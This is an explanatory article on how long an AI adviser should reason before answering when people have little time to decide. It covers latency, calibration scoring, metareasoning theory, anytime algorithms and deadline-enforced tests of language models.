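# How long an AI adviser should think when people have little time to decide

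## What the question means and the terms it needs

An AI adviser is a system that gives a judgement or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Many advisers now run on large language models, programs that read and write text. These models tend to answer hard questions better if they work through the problem before they reply, but this takes time. Suppose a person has two minutes to decide something, and the adviser could reply after one second, thirty or ninety, with a somewhat better answer each time. The longer the adviser takes, the less time the person has to read the answer, check it and act on it. The question is how long the adviser should think before it replies.

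The question comes up in several kinds of work. Officers in a missile warning centre have minutes to judge whether a sensor report shows a real attack. Cyber incident responders may have minutes to hours before an intruder spreads from one machine to the rest of a network. A triage nurse, who sorts patients by urgency, has seconds to a few minutes for each one.

### Where the two minutes go

The decision window is the time from the first usable evidence to the last moment an action can still take effect. It must leave time for evidence to arrive, the request to reach the front of the adviser's queue, the model to reason, the person to read and check the answer, and the chosen action to work. The invented figures below show how a two-minute window divides up when only the model's reasoning time changes.

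| Part of the window (seconds) | Short reasoning | Medium reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence arriving | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Request waiting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model reasoning | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| Action taking effect | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Left for reading and checking | 79 | 50 | −10 |

If the adviser reasons for ninety seconds, its answer arrives ten seconds too late to act on. The adviser could reason for ten seconds less, but saving ten seconds on collecting evidence or carrying out the action would help just as much.

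Latency is the full delay between evidence becoming available and the answer reaching the person, so timing only the model understates it. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models accepted or rejected samples in a simulated automated laboratory. It measured latency from when the software sent the request and also from when the measurement became available. The second measure included the time to prepare the request and the gap the software left between calls, a median of 4.6 seconds. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median latency of about two seconds when it was set to reason first and under one second when it was not, so the wait before the request was longer than the model's own work. The gap between calls was specific to that experiment, and a hospital's figure will differ.

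The fallback is what happens if no usable answer arrives in time. In the simulated laboratory, the software rejects the sample. In triage, the fallback might be the nurse's own judgement or a standing protocol; on a network, it might be that nobody blocks the intruder. The delivered value of an adviser is the worth of the action actually taken, once the fallback has replaced any late answers. Barazandeh and colleagues say that an answer that agrees with the fallback adds nothing, however fast it comes. That is right for a machine that executes the answer itself, but a little too strong when a person decides, since agreement might help a hesitant person act sooner.

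### Tokens are not seconds

Test-time reasoning is the intermediate text or computation that a model produces after it receives a question and before it answers. Models produce text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and developers usually measure reasoning by counting tokens. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. But a person with two minutes to decide needs to know how many seconds the reasoning will take, and the time per token varies a lot.

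Barazandeh and colleagues give a rough rule for it. If the first token appears after *t* seconds and the model then generates *r* tokens per second, an answer of *n* tokens meets a deadline of *s* seconds only if

*n* ≤ *r* × (*s* − *t*).

One test ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor, first with 8 simultaneous requests and then with 56. The average reasoned answer hardly grew, from 1,359 tokens to 1,430, but the average time to receive one rose from 39 seconds to 87. The wait for the first token rose from about 2 seconds to 10, and the speed of each answer fell from 35.8 tokens per second to 17.4. A 45-second deadline therefore left room for roughly 1,500 tokens with 8 requests and 600 with 56. The machine's total output tripled, so an operator who watched only that number would have missed the slowdown. The test covered one model on one processor, and real requests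 seldom all arrive at the same instant, though they come closer to it in a large emergency, when many people turn to the same adviser at once.

Extra hardware gives only a limited speedup. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) found that spreading a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters over four processors made it only 1.7 times as fast on average. Models about a tenth of that size did worse on several processors than on one.

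The delay also depends on whether the computation runs in parallel. A common way to use more computation is to have the model attempt the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) did this with two small models on school mathematics problems. Going from one attempt to eight raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points for one model and 18.4 for the other. When all eight attempts ran as a single batch, the average delay rose from about 5 seconds to between 7.6 and 8.9 seconds. When they ran one after another, the token count was nearly the same, but the 95th-percentile latency (the delay that only one request in twenty exceeds) was about six times that of the batch.

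Some methods cannot run fully in parallel. Beam search, for example, extends several partial solutions a step at a time and drops the weaker ones, so each step has to wait for the one before. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) therefore define a method's value as its accuracy minus a penalty for each token and another for each second. This is a sensible way to model an impatient user. It fits a deadline less well, because delay may do little harm before the deadline, and an answer that comes after it is useless.

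### What users can set

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons, usually by picking a level. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of documentation for its Claude models, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. OpenAI offers settings from none to max, depending on the model. None of these settings is a number of seconds, so an organisation that needs an answer within twenty seconds has to test which level is fast enough.

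Researchers use "fast mode" to mean a setting in which a model answers with little or no test-time reasoning. Some of the strongest models no longer let users turn reasoning off completely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort set to none, and Anthropic tells its users that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic also uses the name *Fast mode* for a different feature, a paid option that runs the same model, with the same capabilities, at up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. This option does little to shorten the wait before the first token. A reply that waits three seconds and then generates for sixty would, at best, finish after 27 seconds instead of 63.

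A reasoning budget is a limit on how many tokens or seconds a model may spend before it must answer. A partial answer is the best answer the model has when it reaches that limit. A model with an ordinary token limit often fails to return one. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a model that hits the output limit while still reasoning returns truncated or empty output. OpenAI describes the same outcome and recommends that developers start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. At 100 tokens per second, a model would take more than four minutes to use them all.

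A designer who wants a partial answer has to arrange for one, for instance by requiring the AI to answer first and revise later. OpenAI suggests asking for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning, so that the user sees some text sooner. A preamble that only restates the problem doesn't help someone who has to act on it, so the designer would have to ask for a provisional judgement.

### Confidence, and how to score it

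Someone with forty seconds to check an answer needs to know how carefully to check it. Stated confidence is how likely the adviser says its answer is to be correct, in numbers or words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish it from the probabilities a model assigns internally to tokens and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be reliable on one of these measures and unreliable on another, and the person using it sees only the text.

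Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of the answers a well-calibrated adviser gives with confidence 0.7, seven in ten should be correct. Calibration is a property of many answers, so one wrong answer at 0.9 does not show that an adviser is poorly calibrated.

The Brier score puts a number on each answer. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower is better. A stated 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the answer is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Now take an adviser that is really right 60% of the time on some kind of case. If it states 0.9, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states an honest 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, for a true probability *q* and a stated probability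 *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term depends on how uncertain the adviser really is. The second is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

A score is a proper scoring rule if it has this property, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. A score can look plausible without being proper. If the score were the plain gap instead of the squared one, the same adviser would expect 0.48 for honestly reporting 0.6 and a better score, 0.40, for claiming certainty, so training on that score would teach it to exaggerate.

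Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, had this problem in mind when he wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that forecasters would state something other than what they expected in order to get a better score. His formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the figures above. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who stated a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

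Expected calibration error, the other common measure, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. If an adviser gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 answers at 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are right (60%), the gaps are 0.15 and 0. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

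An adviser can have a low expected calibration error without helping a person who is short of time decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of the confidence models state before and after they reason, notes that a model can look well calibrated by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. Suppose two advisers are each right on 70 cases out of 100. One states 0.7 every time. The other states 0.9 on 50 cases and is right on 45 of them, and states 0.5 on the other 50 and is right on 25. Both have an expected calibration error of zero, but only the second adviser's confidence shows which cases are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score does distinguish them, at 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second, where lower is better.

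Buyers will have trouble finding either number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Thinking longer, waiting, and making more time

The three ways to deal with having little time to decide are easy to confuse because each looks like "taking more time".

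The adviser can think longer about the same evidence, which helps when the evidence already contains the answer but the adviser has not yet worked it out. The evidence limits how much this can help. In the simulated laboratory of Barazandeh and colleagues, the measurements taken so far determine the exact probability that a sample is good. If that probability is 0.6, more reasoning can bring the adviser's estimate closer to 0.6, but it cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty about the sample.

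Another measurement, such as a second radar, a blood test or the logs from another machine, can provide new evidence. Waiting for it uses the same limited time as thinking, and the model may have nothing to do in the meantime. Whether to wait depends on what is likely to arrive and whether it could change the action. This is a problem in optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop looking and choose. Thinking and waiting can overlap. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a user can send the model new instructions while it works, and it keeps the work it has already completed.

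The organisation can also lengthen the window by using sensors that report earlier or actions that take effect faster. Sometimes a reversible step can delay the deadline, as when a security team disconnects one computer from the network while it investigates. These measures require no extra reasoning from the model, and they give the person more time whatever the model does.

An adviser may perform better with a later deadline because it reasons better or because it sees more data. To find out which, researchers have to keep the evidence the same across deadlines.

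### Where people disagree

One view is that the adviser should answer early so that people have time to catch its mistakes. In the table above, the one-second answer leaves 79 seconds for checking and the thirty-second answer leaves 50. This argument depends on people using the time to find errors. If they mostly glance at the recommendation and agree, the extra 29 seconds help very little.

Others would have the adviser think longer because some errors cannot be undone. Another thirty seconds of reasoning seems a small delay compared with a mistaken retaliatory strike. They can also argue that a person may be unable to check a difficult judgement in a minute, which leaves the model's own accuracy as most of the protection against error. But longer reasoning helps only if it reduces the errors that matter. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* found that accuracy on a set of mathematics problems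 rose with reasoning time and then levelled off, and it is hard to infer from mathematics where accuracy would level off when interpreting a radar track. Waiting can also allow irreversible harm, such as an intruder destroying the backups.

A third view is that nobody should accept the short window as given. People chose where to put the sensors, how many staff to have on shift and which plans require a decision within minutes, and they could choose differently. A fast adviser might make things worse if it persuades an organisation that two minutes is enough. The reply is that attackers and illnesses set some of these deadlines, and that redesigning a warning system takes years, during which officers on duty still have to decide in the time available. An organisation could install a fast adviser and also try to lengthen the window, though lengthening it may come to feel less urgent once the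 adviser seems to be working well.

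## What decision theory says about when to stop thinking

In decision theory, an adviser should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the delay. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out this rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason, and the value of computation is the net benefit of more thinking. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to current models, which should choose the computation with the highest value and act once none has a value above zero. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which is about AI agents that operate computer screens, extends the same test to gathering evidence and checking results, since these also take time.

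The computer scientist Eric Horvitz gives a formula for it. In *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001), the value of thinking for *t* more seconds is

expected value of the later answer − value of the present answer − cost of *t* seconds.

"Value" here means what the answer is worth to whoever acts on it, so a more accurate answer may be no more valuable. Suppose a clinician should start a treatment if the chance of a serious illness is above 30%. The adviser's estimate is 80%, and another twenty seconds of reasoning could move it to between 70% and 90%. The clinician would treat the patient either way, so the extra reasoning would be wasted. If the estimate were 35% and could move to between 20% and 50%, the same twenty seconds might be worthwhile because they could change the decision.

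### How delay changes the right action

The 30% threshold comes from the values assigned to the four possible outcomes. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, treating an ill patient is worth 90 and leaving that patient untreated is worth 20. Treating a healthy patient is worth 70 and leaving that patient untreated is worth 100. Treatment therefore gains 70 points if the patient is ill and loses 30 if the patient is healthy, so it is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.3.

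Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, extend this calculation with time-dependent utility, the value of an action as a function of when someone takes it. If a delay lowers the value of treating an ill patient from 90 to 65, treatment gains only 45 points and the threshold rises to 30 / (30 + 45) = 0.4. A patient with a 35% chance of illness should therefore have been treated at the start but should no longer be treated after the delay, even though the chance of illness is the same.

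How much less should an adviser think when delay becomes more costly? Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study a simple case in which the value of the answer climbs towards 1 along the curve 1 − e^(−*kt*) and each second costs a fixed amount *c*. The adviser should stop when the gain from the next second has fallen to the cost of that second, which happens at

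*t* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, the best stopping time is 23 seconds. Doubling the penalty for delay reduces it to 16 seconds, and doubling it again reduces it to 9. In this model, each doubling takes about seven seconds off the thinking time rather than halving it. The model also counts the time the adviser spends working out when to stop. In a short window, that calculation may lose more than it gains, in which case a limit somebody set in advance would do better.

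Horvitz and Rutledge tried the full calculation in Protos, a program that advised on simplified emergency cases. To measure the harm from each second's delay, they asked what risk of instant, painless death a person would accept to be rid of the illness at once. That risk depends on how late the treatment would otherwise come, so the difference between the risks accepted for two treatment times measures the harm of waiting from the earlier time to the later one. They expressed this harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

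Protos calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of an illness and tightened them as it ran. It stopped when another step was no longer worth the delay, or when both bounds lay on the same side of the treatment threshold, since more calculation could not change the action. In one case, the question was whether a patient needed dangerous ventilation therapy for a severe breathing problem. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and advised against the therapy, and a complete calculation afterwards gave the same advice. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the penalty for delay, Protos ran for 40 seconds.

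Another patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was heart failure, which calls for removing fluid, or a loss of blood volume, which calls for adding it, and the wrong treatment could kill the patient. Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treating for heart failure. When Horvitz and Rutledge entered a lower blood pressure, the program raised the rate at which that treatment lost its value from 0.1% to 0.8% a second, and it made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. At the higher rate, the treatment loses about 21% of its value in 30 seconds and about 60% in 115 seconds.

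These times reflect the computers of 1991 and a method that the researchers chose because its bounds tightened gradually, even though faster exact methods existed. Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the medical judgements himself. The cases illustrate the calculation but provide little evidence about whether it would help patients.

Horvitz and Rutledge also found that making delay more harmful sometimes made Protos compute for longer, because the treatment threshold moved with the bounds and stayed between them. Protos also evaluated only one step at a time, so it could rate each further step as worthwhile even as the expected value of the whole decision kept falling. They began testing versions that looked two or more steps ahead.

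### Reading also takes time

Protos made recommendations as if someone would act on them at once. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, count the time the person spends reading. They worked on displays for the engineers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to keep the engine running, shut it down or redirect fuel to other engines. Keeping it running could destroy the Shuttle, and shutting it down too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

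A computer can easily display extra information, but an engineer needs time to read it. Horvitz and Barry therefore compare the value of the decision the engineer would make after reading the extra information, allowing for the time that takes, to the value of the decision without it. If the information would not change the action, it is better left out. The same holds for an adviser's explanation. At four words a second, an 80-word justification takes twenty seconds to read, which is half of a forty-second window.

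The calculation depends on what the person will do with the information, which may differ between a trainee and an expert. Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained flight engineers to model what trainees believed. The trainers did this by removing the subtler connections from a model of an expert, which took a lot of work. For live monitoring, where only experts made the decisions, Horvitz and Barry preferred to assume that the engineer would act as an expert should.

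### Answers that survive an interruption

To weigh a later answer against an earlier one, an adviser needs some idea of how answers improve with time. A performance profile describes this improvement by giving the expected quality of a method's answer after each amount of computing time. Such profiles are central to Shlomo Zilberstein's 1996 survey of anytime algorithms, which are methods whose answers improve gradually as they run.

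There are two kinds of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A contract algorithm must be given its time limit before it starts, and may return nothing useful if it is stopped sooner. A language model that reasons up to a token limit and then returns truncated text behaves like a contract algorithm that wasn't given its limit in advance.

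A contract algorithm can be made interruptible by restarting it after each run with double the time limit and keeping the last complete answer. If the first limit is one second, the runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds, and so on. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. At 62 seconds, for example, the last complete answer comes from the sixteen-second run, so the user has waited almost four times as long as that answer needed. The factor never exceeds four. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, credit this result to Russell and Zilberstein and cite a later proof that no other schedule on one processor can guarantee a smaller factor.

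Their own paper proves the best possible factor for any number of problems and processors. For *n* problems on *m* processors it is

(*n*/*m*) × ((*m* + *n*)/*n*)^((*m* + *n*)/*m*).

A second processor lowers the factor for one problem from 4 to about 2.6. If one processor has to keep answers ready for two problems, because nobody knows which one a user will ask about, the factor rises to 6.75. An adviser following several patients at once also has to keep several answers ready.

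A guess about the deadline also helps. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes a schedule that lowers the factor to two if the predicted deadline is right and keeps it at four however wrong the prediction is. The designer shifts the doubling schedule so that one run ends about when the deadline is expected. For a forty-second deadline, runs of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 seconds finish after 37.5 seconds. But if there are even two possible deadlines, a schedule built around one of them may do no better than a factor of four.

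The factor measures lost time, and losing time may reduce quality only slightly. If an answer barely improves after ten seconds, having the ten-second answer at forty seconds does little harm. A model that can write a provisional answer and continue from it would also avoid the restarts, if the provisional answer is any good.

### A worked example

Take an adviser whose answers are right 70% of the time after 1 second of reasoning, 82% after 10, 88% after 30 and 90% after 90. A person who has *u* seconds left to check the answer catches a share of the errors equal to

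0.5 × min(*u*/60, 1).

The person therefore catches half the errors with a minute or more to check, a quarter with thirty seconds and none with no time. All these figures are illustrative, and the example assumes the person never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Later sections cover how accurate models are at a deadline and how well people catch errors in practice. The table gives the share of decisions that end up right.

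| Reasoning time | Adviser alone | 120-second window | 40-second window | 20-second window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 70% | 85% | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| 10 seconds | 82% | 91% | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| 30 seconds | 88% | 94% | 89% | too late |
| 90 seconds | 90% | 92.5% | too late | too late |

When the person has 120 seconds to decide, the adviser should think for 30. Thinking for 90 seconds would reduce its errors from 12 in a hundred to 10, but the person would catch only 2.5 of them instead of 6. With a 40-second window, 30 seconds is still best, though it leaves the person only 10 seconds to check the answer. Answering after 10 seconds would let the person catch 4.5 errors instead of 1, but the adviser would make 6 more errors.

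With 20 seconds, the adviser should answer after 10, or 50% of the window. With either 120 or 40 seconds, it should answer after 30, which is 25% of the longer window and 75% of the shorter one. The adviser therefore shouldn't always use the same fraction of the available time, and a shorter window doesn't always call for a faster answer.

The result depends on how well the person checks and how long the action takes. If a full minute of checking caught 90% of errors instead of half, answering after 10 seconds would be slightly better than answering after 30 in the 40-second window, at 90.1% against 89.8%. If the person needs 15 seconds to carry out the decision, a 40-second window leaves 25 for thinking and checking, so the 30-second answer comes too late.

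If the adviser's answer might be late, the best thinking time depends on the fallback. Suppose that, in the 40-second window, the adviser misses the deadline one time in ten when set to think for 30 seconds, and never when set to think for 10. If the fallback is a person whose own judgement is right 80% of the time, the 30-second setting is still better, giving the right decision 88.1% of the time against 86.5% for the 10-second setting. If the fallback is to do nothing, and doing nothing is right only 20% of the time, the 30-second setting falls to 82.1%. The two settings are equally good when the fallback is right 64% of the time.

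For irreversible actions, mistakes should be weighted by how much harm they do. Suppose that wrongly taking an action does nine times as much harm as wrongly holding back. The person should then act only if the probability that the action is right is above 90%. If the table's figures apply to recommendations to act, no answer in the 40-second window meets that threshold, so the person should hold back. With 120 seconds, both the ten-second answer (91%) and the thirty-second answer (94%) meet it. The extra twenty seconds of thinking are also worth nine times as much as they would be if both mistakes were equally bad. If a reversible step is available, the person can take it on an early answer while the adviser works on the irreversible one.

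Finally, suppose the adviser shows a draft after 10 seconds and keeps thinking. In the 40-second window, the person can check the draft for 30 seconds and still get the answer the adviser reaches after 30 seconds of thinking. If all that checking still applies to the final answer, 91% of decisions are right instead of 89%. In the 120-second window, a draft makes it worthwhile for the adviser to think for the full 90 seconds, and 95% of decisions are right. These percentages are upper limits. When the final answer differs from the draft, some of the checking is wasted, and a person who has already begun to act may have to undo something in the last few seconds.

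### How sure to be as the deadline approaches

In the worked example the evidence is fixed. When new evidence keeps arriving, the person or the adviser has to decide how much is enough. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2008), analyse this for a choice between two hypotheses when the deadline is uncertain. After each observation, the decision maker either chooses a hypothesis or waits for another observation. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice, a small amount *c* for each step of waiting, and *d* for missing the deadline.

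Frazier and Yu prove that the best policy is to commit as soon as the probability of one hypothesis passes a threshold, and that this threshold falls over time because fewer observations remain that could change the decision. An early decision might require 90% confidence and a later one only 60%. In their simulations, each observation was like the toss of a coin that came up heads either 45% or 55% of the time. Someone who is 90% sure which coin it is would still be 88% sure after one contrary toss. A single toss can change the choice only if the person is no more than 55% sure of either coin. Anyone surer than that should therefore commit when only one observation is left, but may do better to wait when there are thirty.

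When the deadline was less certain, the best policy was to commit earlier and on less evidence, because the deadline might come at any time. Larger penalties for waiting or for missing the deadline had the same effect. The effect of the penalty for missing the deadline, *d*, was weak, with the thresholds moving earlier roughly in proportion to its logarithm.

The proof needs several assumptions. The decision maker must know how likely each possible deadline is, though not which one will occur. The deadline must also become more likely to come soon the longer it has not come. This condition fails if, for example, an intruder will either strike within two minutes or wait until the following night. Once the two minutes have passed, it may be right to require more evidence again. Finally, missing the deadline must be at least as bad as guessing. If the outcome when no decision is made is safe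 enough, letting time run out can be better than deciding on weak evidence, and the threshold can rise.

The deadline must also be unrelated to which hypothesis is true. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) points out this limit in earlier models of deciding under a deadline. The limit is serious in missile warning and medicine, because a missile arrives only if the alarm is real, and the sickest patients tend to have the least time. In such cases, the fact that nothing has happened yet is evidence about which hypothesis is true.

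Frazier and Yu treat the two errors as equally bad, so their thresholds converge on 50%. If wrongly acting is nine times as harmful as wrongly holding back, the thresholds should converge on 90%. At that ratio, an officer with one second left and a 60% probability of attack should still hold back. A lower threshold for answering does not justify a higher stated confidence, so an adviser that answers at 60% because time has run out should say 60%.

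In Frazier and Yu's model, every observation brings independent information, so the result doesn't apply directly to an AI that thinks longer about the same evidence. The AI's later reasoning steps build on its earlier ones, and an early mistake can carry through to the end.

### Starting early on thin evidence

An adviser can also start thinking while the evidence is still coming in. This gives it more time to compute than waiting would, but it has less evidence to work with, and some of its work may turn out to be useless. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, calls this trade-off the "information–slack dilemma", where slack is the time left for computing.

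Zhang illustrates this with an invented schedule. Four blocks of text arrive after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the text ends at 4 seconds, and an answer is due at 4.5 seconds. A question about the text arrives either at the start or at the end. Once the program knows the question, it can count the relevant facts in 0.25 seconds per block. Until then, it can either build a general index that would answer any likely question, at 0.75 seconds per block, or guess the question, count the facts for that guess and check at the end whether the guess was right. Writing the answer takes another 0.25 seconds in every case.

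| Method | Answer ready (seconds) | Computing time used (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted count, question known at the start | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Targeted count, question known at the end | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| General index | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Guess, correct | 4.50 | 1.75 |
| Guess, wrong | 5.50 | 2.75 |

When the question comes last, waiting for it means missing the deadline by 0.75 seconds. The index is always on time but takes 2.6 times as much computing as the targeted count. A guess that is right 60% of the time produces a timely answer in only 60% of cases, so the index is better if there is enough computing time for it. If computing time is limited to 2.75 seconds, the index exceeds the limit and guessing is better.

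Similarly, an adviser in an emergency department could organise the patient's history while the nurse is still asking questions, which would be useful whatever the diagnosis. It could also assume a diagnosis and begin planning for it, which saves more time if the assumption is right.

Early work can also go wrong when new evidence contradicts the old. Suppose the adviser has assumed that a patient takes no blood thinners and then finds one on the medication list. If it kept a record of which conclusions depended on the assumption, it can drop those and keep the rest. If it blended the assumption into a summary, deleting the original sentence may not be enough, and it may have to start again from the evidence. Zhang argues that the decision to start early should take into account the work of making such repairs. Waiting is better when the early evidence is likely to change and repairs are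 slow, or when the same computer could do something more useful for another user.

Zhang proposes experiments on these questions but reports no measured gains. The framework also assumes that the adviser answers after all the evidence has arrived. In a cyberattack, evidence may keep arriving until the end, and a responder may have to act several times before then.

### Work done before the window opens

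An AI adviser can do some of its thinking before a case arises. Horvitz uses the term "continual computation" for using a computer's idle time to prepare for problems it is likely to face next. To minimize expected delay, the best policy is to work on the most likely problem until it is solved, then the next most likely, however long each takes. A second of this work saves an average of 0.6 seconds of delay if the problem has a 60% chance of arising, but only 0.1 seconds if the chance is 10%.

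The order changes if delay is worse for some problems than for others. Horvitz shows that when harm grows steadily with delay, the computer should rank problems by their probability multiplied by the harm from each second of delay. Suppose the next patient has a 60% chance of a sprained ankle, a 30% chance of chest pain and a 10% chance of a stroke, and that each second of delay causes 1, 5 and 20 units of harm respectively. The products are 0.6, 1.5 and 2, so the adviser should prepare for the stroke first, although it is the least likely. This ranking doesn't work if the harm comes in jumps, as when a treatment stops being possible after a certain time.

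Aircraft collision avoidance systems take preparation much further. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that these systems are most active in the last minute before a possible collision, and that the older one, TCAS, allows the pilot five seconds to respond. Pilots typically receive an instruction about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The newer system, ACAS X, leaves almost no reasoning for that moment. It looks up scores for the possible actions in a table that its developers computed beforehand, and interpolates between the entries, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

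That works because a few numbers, such as the aircraft's relative positions and speeds, describe the situation well, and because ACAS X chooses among only sixteen advisories and "clear of conflict". Nobody could make such a table for every combination of symptoms a patient might describe or every trace an intruder might leave. A hospital or security team could still prepare parts of the answer, such as a summary of each waiting patient's records or a list of computers it can safely disconnect.

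### Where the theory fails

All these calculations need a performance profile, and nobody has an exact one for the case at hand. An average over past cases may hide that some questions need one second and others never get a right answer. Small errors in the profile can also change which thinking time is best. In the 40-second window of the worked example, thinking for 30 seconds beats thinking for 10 only if the thirty-second answer is right at least 85.3% of the time. The assumed figure was 88%, so if that was three percentage points too high, thinking for 10 seconds would be better.

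Even with good profiles, finding the best way to divide up the thinking can take too long. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) proves that the problem is computationally hard in three basic settings, which they say most real systems would face. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin and colleagues give the example of a drone that gravity keeps pulling down while it plans. They conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical in general and turn to approximations. An adviser with only a few settings has an easier task, since its designers can test each one in advance and choose among them with a simple rule.

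The deadline may be just as uncertain. Suppose the window is usually 40 seconds but sometimes 20, and the fallback is right half the time. Thinking for 30 seconds instead of 10 raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points if the window is 40 seconds, but lowers it by 33.5 if the window is 20. Thinking for 10 seconds is therefore better if the chance of the shorter window is above about 7%.

The hardest numbers to obtain are those for the harm done by delays and mistakes. A doctor may be able to compare a minute's delay with a small risk of death, as Horvitz and Rutledge asked, but they found that small changes in the answers could change the recommended action. It is hard to see what comparison would put a number on a mistaken nuclear retaliation, or who would have the right to make it. In less extreme cases, an organisation can often manage without an exact figure. In the example with an occasional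 late answer, the choice between 10 and 30 seconds depended on whether the fallback was right more than 64% of the time. A hospital can choose the longer setting if it knows that its nurses are right much more often than that on their own.

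## Tests of language models under enforced deadlines

When researchers enforce a deadline, they ignore late answers and score the fallback instead. This measures delivered value, which can rank models differently from an ordinary accuracy test. In all the tests below, software carries out the model's answer with no person involved, so a ten-second deadline corresponds to the moment an adviser's answer must reach its user. The user would then need more time to read the answer, check it and act.

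### A laboratory with known best answers

In Barazandeh and colleagues' simulated laboratory, a model receives one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. The simulated process has only 42 possible hidden states, so a short program can calculate the exact probability *p* that the sample is good. Accepting earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the best decision is to accept when *p* is above one half. The task doesn't require a language model, but it lets the researchers calculate the exact average score for each answer.

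Regret is the number of points a model loses by not making the best decision. If a sample is 90% likely to be good, accepting it is worth 0.8 points, so rejecting it has a regret of 0.8. On 1,200 decisions with no deadline, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 in fast mode and 0.057 when it thought first at the low effort setting. The researchers detected no further gain from medium or high effort. At high effort, one in a hundred answers took more than 14.2 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds at low effort.

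This study also gave the model the option of more work on the sample, although too little time remained for any. The prompt gave the durations and the cutoff, but fast mode often failed to work out that nothing more would fit. Its regret was 0.268, of which 0.189 came from choosing to continue when it should have accepted. Thinking cut that part to 0.043. Much of the improvement therefore came from working out that there was no time for more work, which is useful in an emergency but is a different skill from judging the evidence.

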